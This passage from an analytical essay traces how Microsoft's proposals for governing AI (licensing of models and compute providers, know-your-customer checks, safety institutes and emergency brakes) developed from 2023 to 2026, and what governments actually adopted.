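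Openly released models pose a different problem, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a licensed compute provider. Users can also remove its safeguards with a little retraining, which takes far less compute than the original training. The most useful part of Microsoft's plan here is safety approval, because it comes before release. Ord finds the cost of inference somewhat reassuring, since people who download a model would have to pay for the computing that makes it powerful. But Ansari notes that developers are increasingly compressing capable models to run on consumer hardware. The approval tests would therefore have to cover what people might do with a model after modifying it.

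### Compatible rules and wider access

Microsoft's proposals for making countries' AI rules compatible are mostly voluntary and centre on the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the G7's code for AI developers. The G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code. Microsoft supports a voluntary reporting framework in which companies would use shared definitions and templates to explain how they carry out the code's actions. Governments could draw on the same material when they write detailed rules, which Microsoft thinks would be easier than reconciling national rules afterwards.

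Technical standards would supply more of the detail. One standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and outside auditors can certify organisations that follow it. Microsoft also hopes for mutual recognition, under which a certificate from one country is enough to sell a product in another. The EU has such agreements for machinery, medical devices and marine equipment, and the AI Act allows for something similar. Mutual recognition would bind the countries that agreed to it, but Microsoft treats it as a later possibility. It would require tests that all of them trusted, but Microsoft acknowledges that the science of evaluating AI is unsettled.

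Microsoft argues that compatible rules would help small companies as well as large ones. Its example is BeeOdiversity, a Belgian start-up that analyses pollen from beehives to detect pollution and has clients as far away as Oregon and South Africa. The example shows that a small business can use AI across borders, but Microsoft does not name any conflicting rules that have held BeeOdiversity back.

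To make progress inclusive, Microsoft mainly calls for more investment in computing power, access to models, skills and "AI for good", meaning projects on problems such as disease and climate change. Much of what it describes was already under way, including its own training programme, which it says had reached more than 80 million people. It also cites more than $17.5 billion of its planned spending on AI and cloud infrastructure in Australia, Britain, Europe and Japan, which are not the places with the least access. A planned network of computing centres in Latin America, starting in Chile and the Dominican Republic, fits the aim better. Microsoft also accepts that developers may have to limit access to the most capable models until they have dealt with the safety risks, so the risk rules could hinder wider access.

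Microsoft proposes no fund, target or formula for who should pay, although CERN, whose members contribute according to national income, offered a model. A country that joined the risk agreement would have to regulate its developers and compute providers, but would have no guaranteed share of computing power in return. Microsoft suggests technical help for countries setting up AI safety institutes, which would be useful to governments that want to test models themselves. But this is a much smaller incentive than the help that persuaded states to accept the IAEA's inspectors.

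## How did the book serve Microsoft's advocacy, and what became of its proposals?

Microsoft had been asking for much of the book's risk plan for a year before the book came out. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023) set out what the company called a blueprint for regulation, written mainly for the United States. A new government agency would license highly capable models. To get a licence, developers would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and have experts from inside and outside the company test the model. They would also have to monitor it after release. Data centres that ran these models would need licences too, and their operators might have to report customers who seemed to be doing a large training run. The blueprint appeared on 25 May, a week after Sam Altman had asked Congress to license advanced models, and Smith endorsed that request.

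The blueprint's know-your-customer rule was broader than the one in the book. Smith called it "KY3C", for cloud, customers and content. Developers would have to use a licensed cloud, companies would identify their customers for sensitive uses, and AI-made videos and recordings would carry labels for the public. Smith also wanted "safety brakes", which would let people shut down an AI system that controlled something like an electricity grid. The data centre would have a second brake in case the first failed.

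A month later in Brussels, Smith (2023) suggested in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* that the G7 countries, India and Indonesia move ahead together while the EU finished its AI Act. The G7 would draw up a voluntary code, and countries that signed it would write licensing and safety brakes into their own rules. A system that one country had certified as safe could then qualify as safe in another. Smith thought there might also be a case for new international agencies, modelled on ICAO, for high-risk systems.

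Smith had a political reason for wanting a common approach. In May, Representative Ritchie Torres had asked how Congress should balance regulation against the need to stay ahead of China. Smith replied that the EU, Britain, the United States and others should present a single model to the world, according to Treasury & Risk's *Microsoft Calls for a New U.S. Agency to Regulate AI* (2023).

Microsoft continued to support licensing that autumn. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September, Smith (2023) called a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley "a strong and positive step". Their framework would have created an independent oversight body and required companies to register and obtain licences for high-risk AI, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), published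 the same day, explicitly backs the licensing requirement.

| | Blueprint, May 2023 | Brussels chapter, June 2023 | Book, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable models | Licence from a new national agency | Licences in each country that signs a G7 code | Notification first; later, approval from the home government or an accredited assessor |
| Compute providers | Licence | Duties under the same code | Checks and reports first; later, a licence |
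| Know-your-customer | Cloud, customers and content | The same three | Customers who use very large amounts of compute |
| International agreement | A goal, with no mechanism | Voluntary code, mutual recognition, perhaps new agencies | Network of safety institutes and an agreement to share information |

By the time the book came out, Microsoft had softened its position on regulating models. It no longer asked for a new agency, and it used the word "licence" only for compute providers. The book's proposal for approval before release would serve much the same purpose as a model licence, but governments would introduce it only after the safety institutes had agreed on standards. The risk plan also leaves out monitoring after release, which Smith had called essential in 2023, and mentions safety brakes only briefly.

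Because the G7's code did not include licensing, Microsoft uses the code in the book as a basis for voluntary reporting and puts the stricter duties into a separate agreement. The main additions are arrangements for governments to share reports, match them with developers' notifications and recognise each other's approvals.

The timing affects how much the case studies support Microsoft's plan. The company had settled on the plan's two main controls, licences and know-your-customer checks, about five months before it brought the experts to Redmond. The workshop therefore cannot have been the source of those controls, though it may well have shaped the international arrangements.

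### Getting the ideas to governments

Natasha Crampton, who co-wrote the book's foreword, also sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Microsoft discloses this in the May edition and says she served in a personal capacity. Like Microsoft, the body was considering which governance functions AI needs and which institutions should perform them. Its interim report of December 2023 had already listed seven functions, including scientific assessment, common standards and wider access to computing power.

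The overlap with Microsoft's four functions is therefore poor evidence that the company influenced the UN. Crampton could have passed ideas in either direction, and DeepMind researchers had grouped possible AI institutions by function before either text appeared.

The advisory body finished its work in September 2024 with *Governing AI for Humanity*, which China Daily's *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024) lists among the UN's main contributions to AI governance. It recommended an international scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, and a network and a fund to help countries build their own AI capacity. Most of this fits the book's aims, but the UN body went further on access by proposing a fund, which Microsoft had not done. It was more cautious in addressing risk. It thought it was too early for a new international agency,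 and it proposed nothing like Microsoft's scheme for notifying governments and licensing compute providers.

The book's updated edition came out the same month, during the UN's Summit of the Future. In an accompanying note, Microsoft described the UN as well placed to build consensus and promised further discussions, partly through its Global Perspectives fellowship programme. On a livestream from the UN, part of a series Microsoft sponsors, Smith argued that spreading access to AI would take investment as well as safety rules, according to GZERO Media's *For AI access for all, investment is the key*.

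The book attracted little published comment. Law360's *Microsoft Outlines AI Global Governance Goals* announced it to lawyers, and the trade site PYMNTS ran a reworded version of Smith and Crampton's blog post.

### Would the rules favour Microsoft?

Microsoft rents out computing power and sells access to AI models, so both halves of its own scheme would apply to it. It was also closely tied to OpenAI, the best-known developer that the scheme would cover. In the blueprint, Smith writes that Microsoft built a supercomputer in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, and that OpenAI used Microsoft's infrastructure there to develop GPT-4.

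When Smith called for tougher rules again in October 2026, The Business Index's *Why Microsoft Wants AI Regulated Like a Carton of Milk* (2026) asked whether Microsoft was being noble or "quietly building a moat", a barrier against competitors.

The case for suspicion is fairly strong. Security checks, audits and customer records cost money, and a small cloud company would have to pay for them out of much lower revenue than Microsoft's. Developers of highly capable models could rent computing power only from licensed providers, and Microsoft would probably be among the first to qualify. In the blueprint, Microsoft also offered to help governments define the threshold for regulation and the requirements for a licence, so it could influence which competitors the rules covered and how much they had to spend.

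The book gives much of this work to AI safety institutes, which have a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* reports fears that their close ties with companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The institutes cannot easily avoid these ties, because they need good relations with developers to get access to the developers' models. Skinner's chapter warns of capture in the financial bodies, but Microsoft did not apply that warning to its own proposals.

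Microsoft comes closest to an answer in the blueprint, where Smith writes that a licensed data centre need not belong to a giant cloud company "such as Microsoft". AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure could qualify with their own data centres. Licensing would leave developers with several providers to choose from, and the rules on models would apply only to a small number of frontier models.

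This is a better defence of the rules on models than of the rules on compute. With a threshold as high as 10^26 FLOP, a typical start-up would have nothing to report, and the developers affected would mostly be Microsoft's large competitors and its partner OpenAI. The rules on compute could be harder on smaller cloud companies. Smith says they could apply for a licence but doesn't estimate what it would cost, so it is hard to tell how many could afford to compete for frontier developers' business.

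Microsoft's commercial interest doesn't make the safety case wrong. Governments could reduce the danger of capture by setting the requirements themselves, publishing them and scaling fees to a provider's size. They would also have to deal with the conflict that Heim and colleagues identified, in which a compute provider and its partner both benefit from hiding a training run. Smith's assurance about a choice of providers doesn't address it.

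### What governments did

The American notification duty ended when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. A new order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release but explicitly avoided a licensing system, Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*.

That same month, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by early July, but the government had published no standard for either decision.

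So the United States ended up with something like the approval stage of Microsoft's plan, without the agreed tests and thresholds that were supposed to come first. Officials put the two companies through different procedures only weeks apart.

The episode also exposed a gap in the plan. Developers would answer to their home governments, so other countries would have no say when one of those governments blocked a model their people already used. Nolan reports that a British lawmaker complained of hospitals and researchers losing crucial technology overnight, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of relying too heavily on a few providers. Clear rules would have given these users more warning, but Washington would still have made the decision.

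The EU has come closest to the first stage of the plan. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes the AI Act's threshold. This applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so the Commission doesn't depend on foreign governments for the information. However, the Act does not make compute providers report the same training runs, which Microsoft had proposed as a way to catch developers who didn't report.

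Governments launched the network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Microsoft had published the book only days earlier, so the book did not influence the launch. The network's stated mission is to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, which is very different from the role Microsoft wanted the institutes to have in setting and applying legal duties.

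Several governments have since moved away from the word "safety". The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The technical work has continued under the new names. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* lists collaborations with the American centre and other countries' institutes among the company's efforts to improve its own testing.

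Microsoft got most of what it wanted from the OECD. The organisation opened its reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code of Conduct in February 2025, and Microsoft was among the first companies to file a report. Microsoft had hoped the framework would be available as a reference for laws such as the AI Act, and it was ready six months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The framework is the least demanding of the book's proposals, since participation is voluntary and companies describe their own practices.

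Governments chose the UN to build scientific consensus on AI. The Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future, started the process of creating a scientific panel, as Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* explains, and the General Assembly set up the panel the following August. In the May edition, Microsoft had suggested that the safety institutes help choose the research questions. The UN panel serves the function Microsoft named, but through a different institution.

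No government appears to have adopted the book's licensing scheme for compute providers, the most distinctive part of the plan. Enforcement depended on it, because without licensing, a developer that skipped the notification or approval stage could still rent the chips it needed.

### What Microsoft argues now

Microsoft argued less enthusiastically for approval before release in its project on testing, which grew partly out of feedback on the book. In June 2025, it summarised what experts from eight fields had told it. Strict testing before release, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals, gives strong assurance of safety but can be expensive and slow to adapt. Early regulatory choices are also hard to undo. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, by contrast, regulators often use tests to learn about risks and don't treat every result as a reason for enforcement.

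The cases of genome editing and nanoscience challenge the book more directly. Experts in those fields found it hard to set risk thresholds in the abstract, because the dangers become clearer once people apply a technology to a particular use. Highly capable AI models have many uses, yet the book's plan relies on common thresholds for the models themselves. In 2025, Microsoft responded by calling for better tests of both models and the products built on them, and that August it published a white paper on next steps. Microsoft did not withdraw the earlier proposal, but its own research had made it look harder to carry out.

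As Hersey (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*, Smith told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that AI companies did not need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work. These issues differ from the cross-border dangers in the book, so Smith could say this and still want strict rules for frontier models. Smith also called Microsoft's $50 billion investment in AI in the Global South "not nearly enough". The investment still fit the book's aim of inclusive progress better than the spending Microsoft had cited in 2024, most of which was going to rich countries.

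By July, Smith was asking for clearer federal rules. In the interview with Nolan, Smith said that frontier models need assessment before release and that Washington had been right to act on the risk from Fable. But Washington's only tool was export controls. Smith described the result as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses could not plan around it. Foreign customers would not buy American AI unless they could count on a continuous supply. This suggests a simpler commercial motive than keeping competitors out, since a company that sells AI worldwide loses business when its government can withdraw a product without warning.

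Smith went further in a BBC interview in October. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, describes three measures that Smith wanted:

- an emergency brake for AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, both at the company running the model and in the cloud;
- a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems;
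- government evaluators who would sign off frontier models before release.

Smith called the last of these the most important and said voluntary pledges were no longer enough. *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has also urged an emergency brake.

Microsoft therefore still supports model licensing in substance, since a frontier model that needs a government evaluator's approval before release effectively needs a licence. Smith's position in October was closer to the 2023 blueprint than to the book, which had left approval until after the institutes agreed on standards. The brake in the cloud also comes from the blueprint. The duty to inform victims is new, and Smith compared it to existing rules on data breaches.

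It is less clear whether Microsoft still wants governments to license compute providers. Smith's three measures do not include those licences or the know-your-customer checks, although a brake in the cloud would give providers a different role in enforcement.

The international plan has also changed. Smith still wants global rules but now thinks Britain should lead, because he considers its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models. He told the BBC that people in Washington see London differently from Brussels. That may make British proposals easier for the United States to accept, but Britain would still have to persuade the American government to let outside evaluators delay American companies' models.
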